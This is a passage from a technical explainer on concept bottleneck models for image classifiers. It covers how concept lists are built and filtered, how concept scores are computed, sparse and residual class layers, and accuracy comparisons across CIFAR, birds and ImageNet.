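This produced 278 concepts for birds, 73 for skin lesions and 2,648 for ImageNet, at about two US cents per name. De Santis and colleagues treat each name as a hypothesis about what the entry responds to, so they train new concept scores on images that GPT-4.1 has checked for the named concept, rather than using the entries of $h$ as scores. Some names look wrong. For one kind of mole, several concepts refer to skin tone, probably because the highlighting had marked the skin around the mole and GPT-4.1 overinterpreted it.

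Two other methods apply autoencoders to CLIP's embeddings. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao and colleagues, 2024), as De Santis and colleagues describe it, names each direction after the nearest text embedding. This needs no second model, but it works only when CLIP is the backbone, and the nearest text may still be non-visual. Gong and colleagues instead have a multimodal language model describe the images that activate a direction most, summarise the descriptions into candidate concepts and rate each candidate from 1 to 10. They ask for high ratings only if a concept is visible, helps to tell classes apart and is free of shortcuts such as the background. In their bird example, "white bellies" gets 8 and "aquatic environment" gets 3. This rule suits a developer who is building a new classifier, but a user trying to explain a classifier that may depend on the water would need "aquatic environment",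 which the rule would delete.

### Five filters

Raw lists contain duplicates, class names and entries that CLIP can't detect. Oikarinen and colleagues remove these with five filters. The table shows how the filters changed one CIFAR-10 list, which started with 177 concepts.

| Filter | Removes a concept if | Examples removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | it has more than 30 characters | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" | 174 |
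| Class names | its text similarity to a class name is above 0.85 | "a cat", "cars", "animal" | 164 |
| Duplicates | its text similarity to another concept is above 0.9 | "the ocean" (beside "the sea") | 154 |
| Presence | its five highest CLIP scores average below 0.25 | "a mechanic", "passengers", "legs" | 147 |
| Projection | its trained neuron's similarity to CLIP's scores is below 0.45 | "a bed", "a coffee mug", "a wheel" | 142 |

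The length filter keeps explanations readable. It also removes phrases that combine several properties, such as "feline features (e.g., whiskers, ears)", because a single score can't show which property is present. The second filter prevents circular explanations, such as classifying an image as a cat because it contains a cat. The third removes duplicates, which would make explanations longer and harder to follow. For the second and third filters, Oikarinen and colleagues combine similarities from CLIP's text encoder and a separate sentence encoder, so that a match can reflect both appearance and meaning.

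The presence filter removes concepts that hardly occur in the training images. A neuron labelled "a mechanic" can't learn that concept from pictures without mechanics, and would learn to respond to something else. The cut-off is 0.25 for the two CIFAR datasets, whose low-resolution pictures get low similarities from CLIP. It is 0.26 for the bird dataset and 0.28 for the two largest datasets. The projection filter comes last, after the neurons have been trained.

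Both of these last filters depend on CLIP's response to a phrase, which isn't a reliable guide to what the pictures show. CIFAR-10 has classes for horses and deer, yet "legs" and "long legs" fell below the cut-off. "A wheel" failed the projection filter, while "four wheels" passed. The filters can therefore remove a concept that is visible in thousands of images, and later explanations will then omit it or express it through other concepts.

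Accuracy is almost no help in judging whether the filters worked. With all five switched off, the CIFAR-10 model was very slightly more accurate, but the three largest weights for the class "automobile" belonged to "cars", "car" and "a car", and "a bed" had a small positive weight. On ImageNet, the filters cut one list from 9,087 concepts to 4,380, which also allowed training to fit in the memory of the researchers' computer. The researchers chose the cut-offs mainly by trial and error, looking for explanations that seemed useful.

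The models in their main experiments use 128 concepts for CIFAR-10, 824 for CIFAR-100, 211 for birds, 2,202 for Places365 (a benchmark of 365 kinds of scene) and 4,505 for ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure differs from the 142 in the table because the two lists come from separate runs of the prompts. The bird list has only about one concept per species because only one prompt was used for that dataset.

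### Selecting for discrimination and diversity

These filters mostly judge entries one at a time, but the value of a concept also depends on what else is on the list. Yang and colleagues therefore select a whole set. For each class $y$ they have a pool $S_y$ of candidate phrases, from which they choose a subset $C_y$ of $k$ phrases that makes this function as large as possible:

$$F(C_y) = \alpha \sum_{c \in C_y} D(c) + \beta \sum_{s \in S_y} \max_{c \in C_y} \phi(s, c)$$

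The first sum rewards concepts that discriminate between classes. To compute $D(c)$, take the average CLIP similarity between the concept and the training images of each class, and divide by the total over all classes. This gives each class $y'$ a share $p_{y'}$, and

$$D(c) = \sum_{y'} p_{y'} \ln p_{y'}$$

$D$ is 0 if one class has the entire share and reaches its minimum if all classes have equal shares. With three classes the minimum is $-\ln 3$, about −1.099. CLIP's similarities fall in a narrow band, so real values of $D$ are close to the minimum. A concept with average similarities of 0.28, 0.22 and 0.22 clearly favours the first class, but its $D$ is −1.092. The differences in $D$ between concepts are therefore small, and $\alpha$ has to be large enough for them to affect the ranking alongside the second sum.

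That second sum rewards diversity. For every candidate $s$ in the pool, chosen or not, it adds the cosine similarity $\phi$ between the text embeddings of $s$ and the most similar chosen phrase $c$. Once "brown head" is in the set, adding "head with brown colouring" raises the sum very little, whereas adding "long tail" raises it more because a new group of candidates then has a similar phrase in the set.

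Trying every subset would take too long, so Yang and colleagues start with an empty set and repeatedly add the phrase that increases $F$ most. $F$ is submodular, meaning that each phrase adds less as the set grows. If a submodular function also never decreases when a phrase is added, this method always comes within a constant factor of the best possible value.

The discrimination score depends on class labels and can't tell a property of the animal from its surroundings. If tigers are the only class that CLIP associates with jungle, "jungle" scores well. Gong and colleagues select without labels. From their pool of named concepts they choose the set $C$ whose text embeddings best rebuild the embeddings $I_i$ of $N$ sample images:

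$$\min_C \sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{\beta_i} \big\| I_i - R(C)^\top \beta_i \big\|^2$$

The rows of $R(C)$ are the text embeddings of the chosen concepts, and $\beta_i$ contains the concept weights that best reproduce image $i$. This reconstruction criterion favours a list that covers what the embeddings contain, whether or not it separates the classes. Gong and colleagues' algorithm adds one concept at a time and skips any whose vector is a weighted sum of those already chosen. They argue that interventions need this independence.

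### Rating a list before training

Since accuracy says little about a list, a developer needs another way to judge whether it suits a set of images. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, propose a measure that requires no training. They assume that a good list makes a few concepts stand out in each image, while an unsuitable list gives many concepts similar scores. For image $i$ the calculation runs as follows:

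1. Compute the similarity between the image and every concept. Subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation over the training data to get $c_{ik}$ for concept $k$.
2. Keep the 100 highest values, because a longer list would otherwise tend to get a higher result just for its length.
3. Turn these values into shares that add up to 1: $p_{ik} = e^{c_{ik}} / \sum_j e^{c_{ij}}$.
4. Compute the entropy, which measures how evenly the shares are spread, and average it over all images:

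$$H_i = -\sum_{k=1}^{100} p_{ik} \ln p_{ik}$$

The entropy $H$ is 0 if one concept has the whole share and $\ln 100$, about 4.61, if all 100 have equal shares. Lower is better. We can read $e^{H}$ as the number of equally strong concepts that would give the same entropy.

On ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a concept list from GPT-3 scored 3.66, words from the Wikipedia article on Roman law scored 4.50, and random strings of letters scored 4.57. These scores correspond to about 39, 90 and 96 equally strong concepts, so the relevant list is clearly distinguishable from the other two.

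For birds, the human-chosen attributes had an entropy of 4.31, against 4.49 for Roman law and 4.55 for random strings. These values are equivalent to an even spread over about 74, 89 and 95 concepts. The entropy for the bird attributes is probably high partly because all the images show birds and many attributes apply to each of them, so a list can describe an image correctly and still get a high entropy. The cut-off also affects the lists differently, because the top 100 make up more than a quarter of the 370 bird attributes but only about 2% of the 4,751 ImageNet concepts.

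The choice of vision-language model matters even more. All the values above come from SAIL, a newer model whose similarities spread more widely than CLIP's. With CLIP, the relevant list for ImageNet100 got 4.479 and the Roman law list got 4.480. For birds and for Places365, the Roman law list got a better value than the relevant one. Across the four models and three datasets for which Tapli and colleagues report this measure, the Roman law list beat the relevant list in four of twelve comparisons, although they write that the measure clearly separates relevant from irrelevant lists across models. CLIP's entropy is therefore not a reliable way to choose the concept list for a bottleneck built on CLIP.

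They also tested whether the measure can clean up a list. They mixed bird attributes with random strings in a ratio of three to one and repeatedly removed the concept whose removal lowered the entropy most. Of the concepts removed, 17.9% were random strings and the other 82.1% were real bird attributes. When they removed concepts at random, 13.7% were random strings. Both figures are hard to interpret, because a quarter of the list was random strings and removal by chance should have given about 25%.

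### Short lists and long ones

A longer list leaves fewer cues unnamed, but beyond a certain length the names stop restricting the model. Suppose the embedding $z$ has $n$ entries and the $K$ concept scores are $Cz$, where each row of $C$ is a concept vector. If $C$ contains $n$ linearly independent rows, the scores determine $z$ exactly, so an unrestricted class layer can reproduce any linear probe, whatever the concepts are called. De Santis and colleagues cite several studies in which this happened in practice once $K$ reached about half of $n$, and even random words then gave similar accuracy. Oikarinen and colleagues' ImageNet list far exceeds that point, with 4,505 concepts for a backbone that outputs 2,048 numbers. Their model is still restricted because its class layer is sparse, with only 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

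De Santis and colleagues conclude that a developer should limit the number of concepts behind each decision but allow the concept list to be long. For example, the ImageNet class "pineapple" includes peeled fruit and plants in a field. Recognising both takes many concepts, although any single photograph needs only a few of them. The researchers therefore measure the average number of concepts needed to make up 95% of the total contribution to a class score, and compare lists at the same number.

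At about five concepts per decision, their discovered lists gave more accurate models than GPT-3 lists on birds, skin lesions and ImageNet, while the general CLIP concepts of *Discover-then-Name* did worst. The discovered concepts were also easier to learn. For a typical bird concept, the model scored an image with the concept above an image without it 90% of the time, compared with 62% for a rival model with a language-model list and 50% for guessing. For skin lesions the figures were 81% and 73%. But the two models learned from different automatic annotators, and each was tested on its own concepts with machine-made labels, so part of the advantage may come from better labelling.

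Zhang and colleagues keep the vocabulary small by organising it. They have a language model describe each class freely, summarise the descriptions into general attributes such as colour and shape, and then fill in any attribute that a class still lacks. This gives 37 attributes for birds and 55 for ImageNet, while an earlier attribute set they compare against has only 7 for birds. Every class gets one description per attribute, such as "dark grey" for the colour of the sooty albatross. The model scores a class only on its own descriptions, so "jungle" can't count towards "tiger" unless it appears in the tiger's description. But this structure controls only the words, so if CLIP's similarity to "orange with black stripes" rises when there is jungle in the picture, the jungle still affects the prediction.

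For medical images and other specialised fields, Oikarinen and colleagues advise against relying on their own automatic method where human concept labels exist. GPT-3 may omit signs a specialist would consider essential, and CLIP may fail to recognise the signs GPT-3 does list. They suggest that automatic list-making would work best with a human expert involved.

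## Scoring the concepts and predicting the class

With a concept list in hand, a developer can turn almost any trained network into a concept bottleneck model without changing the network itself. The backbone stays frozen, so it has to process each training image only once. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run every training image through the backbone and save its embedding $z$.
2. Compute from each embedding a score $c_j$ for every concept $j$ on the list.
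3. Standardise the scores. For each concept, subtract the mean over the training images and divide by the standard deviation, so that a score of 2 means two standard deviations above the average image. Some methods skip this step.
4. Fit a linear class layer that predicts the class from the scores, usually with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero.

Oikarinen and colleagues needed between a few minutes and 20 hours for the whole run on one graphics processor, depending on the dataset. Most of that time was spent saving the outputs of the backbone and CLIP. The methods below differ mainly in step 2, where a score can get its meaning from example images, CLIP's text encoder, a layer that imitates CLIP, or an object detector.

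### Concept vectors from example images

Yuksekgonul and colleagues take the concept vector $v_j$ from a linear separator fitted to example images and project the embedding on it:

$$c_j = \frac{z \cdot v_j}{\lVert v_j \rVert^2}$$

Multiplying $v_j$ by its score gives the multiple of $v_j$ closest to $z$. For $z = (3, 4)$ and $v_j = (2, 0)$, the score is $6/4 = 1.5$, and $1.5 \cdot (2, 0) = (3, 0)$ is the point nearest to $z$ on the line through the origin and $v_j$.

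Fitting concept vectors to example images works with any backbone because the example images pass through the same network as the images of the task. Yuksekgonul's team used this method on two standard image networks, an Inception network for skin lesions and a ResNet-18 for birds. But each set of vectors works with only one backbone, so a developer who switches to another has to fit them all again.

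Every training photograph in the bird dataset has attribute labels, so the dataset can also be used to measure how much denser labels help. On the same frozen ResNet-18, a bottleneck trained on all of these labels, in the manner of Koh and colleagues, was right 62.9% of the time, compared with 58.8% for the one with concept vectors. Having labels on every image therefore improved accuracy by about four percentage points.

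### CLIP's text embeddings as they are

If there are no example images, the text embedding $t_j$ of a phrase can replace $v_j$. Yang and colleagues use the dot product $z \cdot t_j$, which matches the formula above when $t_j$ has length 1. This step requires no training.

However, $z$ and $t_j$ must lie in the same space, so the backbone must be the image encoder of CLIP or of another model with a matching text encoder. The directions in a bird classifier's embedding space are unrelated to CLIP's text embeddings. The two kinds of vector may not even have the same number of entries, and then their dot product is undefined.

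CLIP's similarities fall in a narrow band, but this matters less here than when a person reads a single score. If the gap between image and text embeddings lowers every concept score by 0.2, each class score changes by −0.2 times the sum of that class's weights. This change is the same for every image, so the constant in the class layer can cancel it. Standardising the concept scores beforehand also removes the offset.

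Neither remedy helps if CLIP misjudges a concept in some images but not in others. *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) reports that a bottleneck of CLIP scores classified 75.84% of birds correctly with a concept accuracy of 24.43%. Accurate class predictions are therefore weak evidence that the scores measure the concepts they are named after.

### A layer that imitates CLIP's scores

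Oikarinen and colleagues use CLIP only during training, so they can use any backbone. They first compute CLIP's similarity between every training image and every concept phrase. The similarities for concept $j$ form a column $p_j$, with one entry per image. They then add a linear layer to the frozen backbone, with one neuron per concept, which computes the scores $W_c z$. Neuron $j$'s scores on the training images form a second column, $q_j$. The weights $W_c$ start out random, and training adjusts them to make each $q_j$ as similar to $p_j$ as possible.

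Their measure of closeness is a cubed cosine similarity:

$$\mathrm{sim}(q_j, p_j) = \frac{\bar q_j^{\,3} \cdot \bar p_j^{\,3}}{\lVert \bar q_j^{\,3} \rVert \, \lVert \bar p_j^{\,3} \rVert}$$

The bar marks a standardised column, and each entry is cubed separately. Training maximises the sum of these similarities over all concepts and stops when the similarity on validation images begins to fall.

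Because both columns are standardised, a neuron only has to match the pattern of CLIP's similarities across images, not their size. Cubing then gives most of the influence to images with extreme scores. In a plain cosine similarity, an image where both columns are three standard deviations above the mean adds $3 \cdot 3 = 9$ to the dot product, while an image where both are one above adds 1. With cubing, the first image adds $27 \cdot 27 = 729$ and the second still adds 1.

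Cubing suits concepts that are absent from most images. For "a steering wheel", it matters whether the neuron responds to the few photographs that show one, but its ranking of the thousands of others hardly matters. Cubing also keeps negative entries negative, whereas squaring would make an image far below average look like one far above it.

Oikarinen's team tested the measure on the last layer of an ImageNet classifier, where each neuron corresponds to a known class. Averaged over four sets of test images, plain cosine similarity matched 10% of the neurons to the right class name, and the cubed version matched 63%. An existing measure reached 77%, but it isn't differentiable, so it can't be used as a training objective.

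Tapli and colleagues also train on the similarities of a vision-language model, but they replace the single layer with a small network of two linear layers with a ReLU between them. The ReLU is meant to keep the model from acting as an ordinary linear probe, as linear bottlenecks with long concept lists can. Their loss is the mean squared difference from the standardised similarities, which doesn't emphasise images with extreme scores the way cubing does.

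### Labels from an object detector

A CLIP similarity describes the image as a whole and comes without a location. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, instead get their labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector that takes phrases and returns boxes around the matching regions, each with a confidence value. For each training image they proceed as follows:

1. Prompt the detector with the concepts that a language model has listed for the image's class.
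2. Discard every box whose confidence does not exceed a threshold.
3. Set the label $o_j$ to 1 if a box for concept $j$ remains, and to 0 otherwise.

Concepts that never get a box in any image drop off the list, which is meant to remove entries such as "loud music". A layer on the frozen backbone then learns to predict the labels. If it gives concept $j$ the probability $\hat o_j$, the loss for one image is

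$$-\sum_j \big[\, o_j \ln \hat o_j + (1 - o_j) \ln (1 - \hat o_j) \,\big]$$

Srivastava's team also use the boxes to create extra training data. They crop images to a randomly chosen box and keep only that box's concept as the label. When a crop shows little more than a beak, the layer has few other cues for predicting "long beak".

This method works with any backbone, but only for concepts that a box can enclose. Tapli and colleagues object that it misses context and abstract or relational properties. Step 1 also limits the detector to concepts on the list for the image's own class. If "black wings" is on the crow's list but not on the blackbird's, a photograph of a blackbird gets a 0 for "black wings" even when they are clearly visible. The labels therefore carry some information about the class, much as the majority vote did in the 2020 bird experiment.

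| Source of the scores | Backbone | What the developer needs | What needs training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example images | any | labelled examples of every concept | one linear separator per concept |
| CLIP text embeddings | CLIP's image encoder | one phrase per concept | nothing |
| Imitation of CLIP | any | one phrase per concept and unlabelled images | one layer |
| Object detector | any | phrases for each class and images with class labels | one layer |

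### The sparse class layer

The class layer turns the scores into one number per class:

$$s_k = b_k + \sum_j w_{kj}\, c_j$$

Oikarinen and colleagues fit it by minimising cross-entropy, a loss that is large when the true class gets a low probability, plus $\lambda$ times a penalty on the weights:

$$R = \alpha \sum_{k,j} |w_{kj}| + \frac{1 - \alpha}{2} \sum_{k,j} w_{kj}^2$$

This is the elastic-net penalty. Yuksekgonul and colleagues use nearly the same formula. Both teams set $\alpha$ to 0.99, so the absolute values dominate the penalty.

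The absolute values in the penalty can make weights exactly zero. Suppose the loss for a single weight, without a penalty, is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w - a)^2$, which is lowest at $w = a$. Adding $\lambda |w|$ moves the best value towards zero by $\lambda$, stopping at zero if it gets there. With $\lambda = 0.3$, a weight of 0.8 becomes 0.5 and a weight of 0.25 becomes 0. Adding $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda w^2$ instead divides the weight by $1 + \lambda$, which never makes a nonzero weight zero. The same two weights become about 0.62 and 0.19.

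The small squared part of the penalty helps when two concepts nearly always occur together, because it is smallest when they share the weight equally. The absolute-value part is the same however they divide a given total weight. The penalty is also a reason to standardise the scores, since a concept whose scores barely vary would otherwise need a large weight to have any effect, and that weight would be penalised heavily.

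The size of $\lambda$ determines how many weights are non-zero. Oikarinen's team chose it so that each class had 25 to 35 non-zero weights, because they found that explanations were still interpretable and accuracy was still good with that many. Their ImageNet model had 34,550 non-zero weights out of about 4.5 million.

Without the penalty, accuracy rose from 71.95% to 74.09% on ImageNet and from 43.68% to 48.25% on Places365, with no gain on birds. But the explanations became useless. For a photograph of a toy poodle, the ten concepts that contributed most included "a marshmallow" and "a person in a lab coat", and together they made up almost none of the class score. More than 4,500 other concepts supplied the rest.

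Thirty concepts are still a lot for a person to check. Srivastava and colleagues therefore compare models at the same number of effective concepts, which is the average number of non-zero weights per class. With five per class, their model beat earlier bottlenecks by 4.27 to 51.09 percentage points across five benchmarks. The limit reduces accuracy most in models with a dense class layer, so the largest margins may be due more to this effect than to better concept scores.

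Yang and colleagues instead pass the class layer's weights through a softmax, which makes them all positive, so a concept can't count against a class. Each weight starts higher if GPT-3 wrote the concept for that class. The softmax raised average accuracy over 11 datasets from 52.7% to 63.0% with one training image per class, and from 81.3% to 85.7% with all training images. But no weight is exactly zero, so with 50 concepts per class, an ImageNet class score is a sum of 50,000 terms.

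### A lemon and an orange

This example uses invented numbers and only three concepts. Suppose a photograph has standardised scores of 2.0 for "yellow skin", 0.5 for "round shape" and −0.5 for "pointed ends", and the constants $b_k$ are zero. Each concept's contribution is its score times its weight.

| Concept | Score | Lemon weight | Contribution to lemon | Orange weight | Contribution to orange |
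|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow skin | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Round shape | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Pointed ends | −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Class score | | | 1.4 | | −0.5 |

The model predicts "lemon", and the concepts' contributions to its score explain why. Yellow skin contributes more than the whole lemon score, and the weak sign of pointed ends subtracts a little. If these were the only two classes, a softmax would give "lemon" a probability of about 87%.

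Subtracting the last contribution column from the lemon column shows why the model scores "lemon" above "orange". Yellow skin adds 2.6 to lemon's lead, while round shape and pointed ends reduce it by 0.3 and 0.4, leaving a margin of 1.9.

"Pointed ends" adds 0.2 to the orange score because its negative score is multiplied by a negative weight. Oikarinen and colleagues label such contributions "NOT pointed ends" in their charts. One of their bird explanations gives "a red head" as the main reason for "red-headed woodpecker" and the absence of "a rosy breast" as another. Srivastava and colleagues consider such negative reasons less informative, since a bird lacks countless things. A score of −0.5 means only that the photograph scores somewhat below the training average for that concept, so the fruit may still have pointed ends.

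The real ImageNet model from Oikarinen's team has a similar rule for oranges and lemons. "Citrus fruit" is strongly linked to both classes, orange colours raise the score for "orange", and yellow colours and limes raise the score for "lemon". The model's largest weights are usually between 0.5 and 1.

The contributions and the constant add up exactly to the class score, so this step involves no approximation. But the calculation from pixels to "yellow skin: 2.0" is still as opaque as in any other network. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also caution that a concept's weight may differ from its causal effect, because concepts interact.

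### The residual term

If a concept list is too poor for the task, the bottleneck will be less accurate than the original model. Yuksekgonul and colleagues recover the difference with a second linear path that bypasses the concepts:

$$s_k = b_k + \sum_j w_{kj}\, c_j + r_k \cdot z$$

This version is called PCBM-h, for hybrid post-hoc concept bottleneck model. Training fits the concept weights first, freezes them, and then fits the residual weights $r_k$ (along with a constant) to correct the remaining errors. The concept weights are therefore the same with or without the residual, so removing it restores the plain bottleneck. But $r_k$ multiplies the coordinates of the raw embedding, which have no names.

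In the invented example, suppose the residual adds −1.0 to the lemon score and 1.2 to the orange score. The totals are then 0.4 and 0.7, so the model predicts "orange", even though the named contributions are unchanged and still favour "lemon".

Yuksekgonul's team examined how often the residual overrides the concepts on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The residual changed the prediction mostly when the concept-only model had low confidence. These changes corrected mistakes, but the concepts don't explain the changed predictions.

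In their CIFAR-100 results with labelled concepts, the residual raised accuracy from 52.0% to 68.0%. So for at least 16 of every 100 test images, the model was right only because of the residual, which doesn't use named concepts. That is nearly a quarter of its correct answers. With concepts from CLIP, the figure is at least 9 in 100 images.

Yang and colleagues object that such a model is in effect an ensemble of a bottleneck and an ordinary classifier. Oikarinen and colleagues leave it out of their accuracy comparison for a similar reason.

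Shang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models*, try to express the residual in named concepts. Instead of using $r_k \cdot z$, they expand the set of concept vectors with a few extra vectors whose directions they learn during training. The scores from these extra vectors don't yet have a meaning a person could state.

The method then replaces these vectors one at a time. Each replacement learns to improve the class prediction, while a second loss pulls it towards the text embeddings of words from a large candidate list:

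$$L_{\text{sim}} = 1 - \frac{1}{M} \sum_{e \,\in\, \text{top } M} \cos(v, e)$$

Here $v$ is the new vector and the sum runs over the $M$ candidates most similar to it. Once all the extra vectors have become concepts, the model predicts the class using only named concepts. Shang's team report accuracy comparable to black-box models on several datasets. Each new name fits better the closer its vector ends up to the word, but the two losses may conflict, which can keep the vector from getting close.

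### Accuracy on CIFAR-100 and birds

Comparisons between bottlenecks are easy to misread because the backbones often differ. Some results on CIFAR-100 are easier to compare because three teams used the image encoder of the same small CLIP model.

| Model | Concepts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Yuksekgonul and colleagues, labelled concepts | 170 | 52.0% |
| Yuksekgonul and colleagues, CLIP concepts | 527 | 60.0% |
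| Oikarinen and colleagues | 824 | 65.1% |
| Yang and colleagues | 5,000 | 69.1% |
| Yuksekgonul and colleagues, CLIP concepts and residual | 527 | 69.1% |
| Linear probe | none | 70.1% |

Among the models without a residual, accuracy rises with the number of concepts. The scoring methods and class layers also differ, so the table can't show how much of the gain comes from the number of concepts alone. The older results also don't quite match across papers. Yang's and Oikarinen's teams both cite 56.0% for the model with CLIP concepts, presumably from an earlier version of the work. That figure makes their own improvement look larger.

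Yuksekgonul and colleagues say their plain bottleneck performs comparably to the original model on every dataset except CIFAR-100. This is true for one skin lesion dataset, where the bottleneck scored 0.947 and the original model 0.963 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. But the claim somewhat overstates the results on CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell from 88.8% to 77.7% with labelled concepts and to 83.3% with CLIP concepts.

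The bird results show why each bottleneck should be compared with its own backbone. Oikarinen and colleagues report 74.3% for their model and cite 59.6% for the post-hoc one, an apparent lead of almost 15 points. Both teams name the same publicly available ResNet-18, but without a bottleneck, Yuksekgonul's team measured 61.2% for this network and Oikarinen's team measured 76.7%. Yuksekgonul's own paper reports 58.8% for the post-hoc model, so each bottleneck scored about 2.4 points below its own backbone. The lead therefore comes almost entirely from the different baselines. The newer method still has the advantage that it needed no human concept labels.

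### ImageNet and small training sets

Oikarinen and colleagues were the first, to their knowledge, to build a concept bottleneck for ImageNet. It was 71.95% accurate, compared with 76.13% for the ResNet-50 it was built on. Their version with a dense class layer shows where the 4.2-point loss came from. Predicting through the concept scores lowered accuracy by 2.0 points, and making the class layer sparse lowered it by another 2.1. On Places365, nearly all of the loss came from sparsity.

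They argue that the bottleneck itself does not reduce accuracy, because a sparse class layer directly on the backbone's embeddings does about as well as the bottleneck. That layer scored 74.35% on ImageNet, 2.4 points above the bottleneck, but it was 6.8 points below on CIFAR-100 and 5.2 points below on Places365. So with 25 to 35 weights per class, named concepts can be better inputs than the embedding's own coordinates.

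Yang and colleagues used a much larger CLIP model and got 83.97% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 83.90% for a linear probe. Both figures may be slightly too high because they come from the development set, which was also used to choose settings. The two methods also had slightly different inputs, since the probe used CLIP's embeddings from just before their projection into the space shared with text.

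Averaged over 11 datasets, the bottleneck was more accurate than the probe when training images were scarce. It scored 63.4% against the probe's 51.7% with one image per class, and 68.1% against 65.1% with two. The probe was ahead from four images upwards, and led by 87.4% to 85.7% with all the training data. Yang's team report that their model is 1.5% more accurate on average, but this average covers all six training-set sizes and the lead depends on the two smallest. GPT-3's descriptions seem to substitute for missing examples and to lose their value once there are enough.

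With all the data, the bottleneck still trailed the probe by 0.1 points on flowers, 2.6 on birds and 4.4 on textures. On Food-101, the bottleneck reached 92.5% and the probe 93.2%, and He and colleagues' bottleneck of common English words scored between them.

### Distillation and newer backbones

Tapli and colleagues (2026) try to narrow the gap without a residual path. They train a linear probe on the backbone's embeddings and use it as a teacher for the class layer, a technique known as distillation. The class layer still learns from the true labels, but also from the probabilities that the probe assigns to all the classes. For a photograph labeled "lemon", the probe might give 80% to "lemon", 15% to "orange" and 5% to "tennis ball". These probabilities indicate which classes look alike, which the label alone does not.

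In its standard form, the extra term in the loss for one image is

$$\beta\, T^2 \sum_k p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{\hat p_k}$$

where $p_k$ and $\hat p_k$ are the probabilities from the probe and from the class layer. The temperature $T$ divides all class scores before the softmax, which makes small probabilities more visible. Two classes with scores of 3 and 1 get 88% and 12% at $T = 1$, but 73% and 27% at $T = 2$. Tapli's team use temperatures of 2 and 4.

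Distillation happens after the concept scores are complete, so it changes only how the class layer weights them. With a ResNet-50, it raised accuracy on ImageNet100 from 82.27% to 85.47%, compared with 91.30% for the probe. On Places365, it raised accuracy from 33.64% to 35.44%, compared with 47.33% for the probe. Distillation closed about a third of the gap to the probe on ImageNet100 and about an eighth on Places365.

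The Places365 result is also below the 43.68% that Oikarinen's team got with a ResNet-50 and a purely linear model. The two teams used different vision-language models, but Tapli's team acknowledge that their non-linear scoring layer reduces accuracy.

Newer backbones made a larger difference. The table gives ImageNet100 accuracy for four backbones, each combined with concept scores from each of four vision-language models (CLIP, SAIL, FLAIR and SigLIP).

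| Backbone | Linear probe | Least accurate bottleneck | Most accurate bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 91.30% | 85.56% (SAIL) | 90.12% (SigLIP) |
| DINOv2 | 92.72% | 89.28% (SAIL) | 92.22% (CLIP) |
| Franca | 94.10% | 88.40% (SAIL) | 93.68% (SigLIP) |
| Perception Encoder | 96.56% | 93.56% (SAIL) | 96.14% (SigLIP) |

With the right vision-language model, the three newer backbones lose half a point of accuracy or less. SAIL, whose similarities clearly separated relevant concept lists from one about Roman law, gives the least accurate bottleneck in every row. A developer who picks the best model for judging concept lists may therefore get a less accurate classifier.

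Tapli and colleagues also compare their best results with published ones. With the Perception Encoder, a recent backbone, they report 92.50% on CIFAR-100 and 81.56% on the full ImageNet. Yang's model reached 86.82% and 83.97% with a large CLIP model from 2021, and Oikarinen's reached 65.13% and 71.95% with a small CLIP model and a ResNet-50. The 27-point lead over Oikarinen's model on CIFAR-100 can't be a measure of the method, because that model's own linear probe reached only 70.1%. On ImageNet, Yang's model scored highest despite its older backbone.

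## Explaining a classifier without replacing it

Suppose a hospital already uses a network that grades x-rays and wants to know how it reaches its grades. A bottleneck model trained on the same x-rays can't explain this, because it is a second classifier with its own weights and mistakes. Even if both classifiers are right on 80% of images, they can disagree on up to 40% of them. Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025), in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, add that a bottleneck trained on CLIP's concept scores can inherit CLIP's faults, such as its tendency to classify an object by the text written on it.

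Accuracy is therefore not enough to judge a description of an existing classifier. We also need to know how often the description leads to the classifier's own prediction for an image, and how much of the embedding or class score the named concepts leave out, which we call the remainder.

### A CLIP embedding as a sum of words

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, describe CLIP's image embeddings. A list of similarities would be a clumsy description because every word gets a value and near-synonyms all score high together. SpLiCE instead looks for a few words whose embeddings add up to the image's embedding:

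1. Build a vocabulary from the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of image–caption pairs. It contains the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases, after removing near-duplicates and phrases that mean little more than their two words together.
2. Subtract the average image embedding $\mu$ from the image's embedding, and the average vocabulary embedding from each word's. Rescale every result to length 1. Call the image's vector $z$ and make the word vectors $c_j$ the columns of a matrix $C$.
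3. Find the weights that solve

$$\min_{w \ge 0} \; \lVert Cw - z \rVert^2 + 2\lambda \sum_j w_j$$

The centring in step 2 is necessary because CLIP places images and texts in separate regions. Without centring, a sum of text vectors with positive weights would stay in the text region, far from any image vector. In step 3, the second term sets most weights to zero, as the penalty on a sparse class layer does. Bhalla and colleagues choose $\lambda$ so that 5 to 20 words usually remain.

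If the word vectors were all perpendicular, each weight would be $c_j \cdot z - \lambda$, or zero if that is negative. Real word vectors overlap, so giving weight to one word lowers the weights of similar words. Suppose "dog" has a dot product of 0.60 with the image and "puppy" has 0.55, the two words have a dot product of 0.9 with each other, and $\lambda$ is 0.25. "Dog" gets a weight of $0.60 - 0.25 = 0.35$. "Puppy" would get $0.55 - 0.25 = 0.30$ on its own, but "dog" already accounts for $0.9 \cdot 0.35 = 0.315$ of its dot product with the image. The remaining $0.55 - 0.315 = 0.235$ is less than $\lambda$, so "puppy" gets a weight of zero.

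The weights can't be negative because few words have an opposite, so a weight of −0.3 on "tiger" wouldn't describe anything in the picture. When Bhalla and colleagues allowed negative weights, the sum came slightly closer to the embedding, but the chosen words matched human captions less well.

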